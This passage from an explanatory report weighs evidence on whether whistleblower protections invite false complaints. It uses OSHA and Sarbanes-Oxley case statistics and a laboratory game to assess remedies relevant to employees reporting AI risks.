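Critics can point to the Labor Department's record as evidence that whistleblowers abuse the law. The department dismissed most early Sarbanes-Oxley complaints. Law professor Richard Moberly found that employees won only 3.6 percent of cases at the initial stage during the Act's first three years. Later results look similar across all the whistleblower laws enforced by OSHA, the department's safety agency. In fiscal 2012, 1,665 complaints were dismissed, 565 were withdrawn and 405 were settled, according to ISHN's *OSHA whistleblower claims* (2013).

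These figures are weak evidence of whether the original warnings were true. A retaliation complaint can fail because the employee missed a deadline, worked for a private subsidiary or could not prove why the company had dismissed her. The investigators also made mistakes. Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program* describes an official audit of cases under three laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley, in the year to October 2009. OSHA found merit in 2 percent of cases, but about 80 percent of its investigations left out at least one essential step.

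Complaint numbers are better evidence on whether protections invite a flood of bad complaints. Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports based on reasonable beliefs at every listed company in the United States, yet OSHA completed only 163 cases under it in fiscal 2018 and 114 in fiscal 2023. Those totals leave out complaints that OSHA closed before opening an investigation, as well as safety or fraud reports that never led to a retaliation claim. Even so, totals this low are hard to reconcile with the idea that poor performers routinely use the Act to protect themselves.

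Even so, OSHA has few staff to spare. JD Supra reports that a budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut the agency's whistleblower staff to 76, about 67 percent of the current number, which implies it has about 113 now. In fiscal 2023 it completed 3,649 cases, or roughly 32 for each of today's staff. A hundred AI complaints a year would add less than 3 percent to that caseload, although each might take much longer than a typical case.

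Comparable figures for AI do not exist yet. As of early December 2026, neither California nor the European Commission appears to have published a count of employee reports received through its AI channel. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised annual summaries from January 2027.

### Which remedies for abuse have evidence behind them?

Withdrawing protection only from people who knowingly lie has some indirect support. Every false report in the Hamburg game was a lie, so the fact-based rule withdrew protection only from liars, and it cut false reports by low performers from 72 to 19 percent. A rule against knowing falsehood could deter Colin in the same way without removing Mara's protection. But prosecutors in the game always learned the truth when they investigated. A real investigator could prove that Colin altered a log, but would struggle to prove that Petra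 did not believe her own complaint.

Nobody in the game paid a fine for a false report, so it offers no comparable support for fining liars. Appealing to their conscience may not reduce false reports. In one version from the 2017 draft, the employer lost 10 points in each investigation, even if innocent, and employees made about as many false reports as before.

Early screening has better evidence from the field. The Justice Department investigates False Claims Act lawsuits in secret before deciding which to join, and it handled the additional lawsuits without joining a smaller share. But screening can be careless, as OSHA's audit shows, and it can also be biased. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2025) describes a study of whether OSHA's response to complaints varied with the racial make-up of the workplace. This matters because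 employees prompt more than half of OSHA's inspections. A screener for AI reports should also use a low threshold, since one who kept only the warnings that were probably true would discard Mara's.

Sending reports to a confidential recipient is a sensible way to protect secrets, but none of these studies measured leaks. False Claims Act lawsuits stay sealed while the government investigates, so confidential reporting is at least workable. Hiding the reporter's identity from the manager is a different measure, and the evidence on it is weak. In Wallmeier and Promann's experiment, anonymity without protection from financial loss raised true reports from 72 to 84 percent and false ones from 13 to 22 percent, but both changes could be due to chance.

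The Hamburg game also gives some support for keeping performance management separate from objections. In another version, replacements were no more productive than low performers, so employers had no business reason to dismiss low performers. When any report brought protection, low performers in this version reported falsely 61 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent when employers had such a reason. Strategic complaints therefore come partly from people who expect to lose their jobs anyway. But 61 percent is still high, and a real company cannot remove the reason for dismissal as the experiment did.

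A company can, however, record its reasons before an objection arrives. If Petra's manager had written down the dismissal plan and the evidence for it before her report, the company would have a good chance of showing that it would have dismissed her anyway. It could also ask someone who does not know about the report to review her work. No study cited here has tested either step in a real workplace, but both take little effort, and the company can still check whether the test used too few runs.
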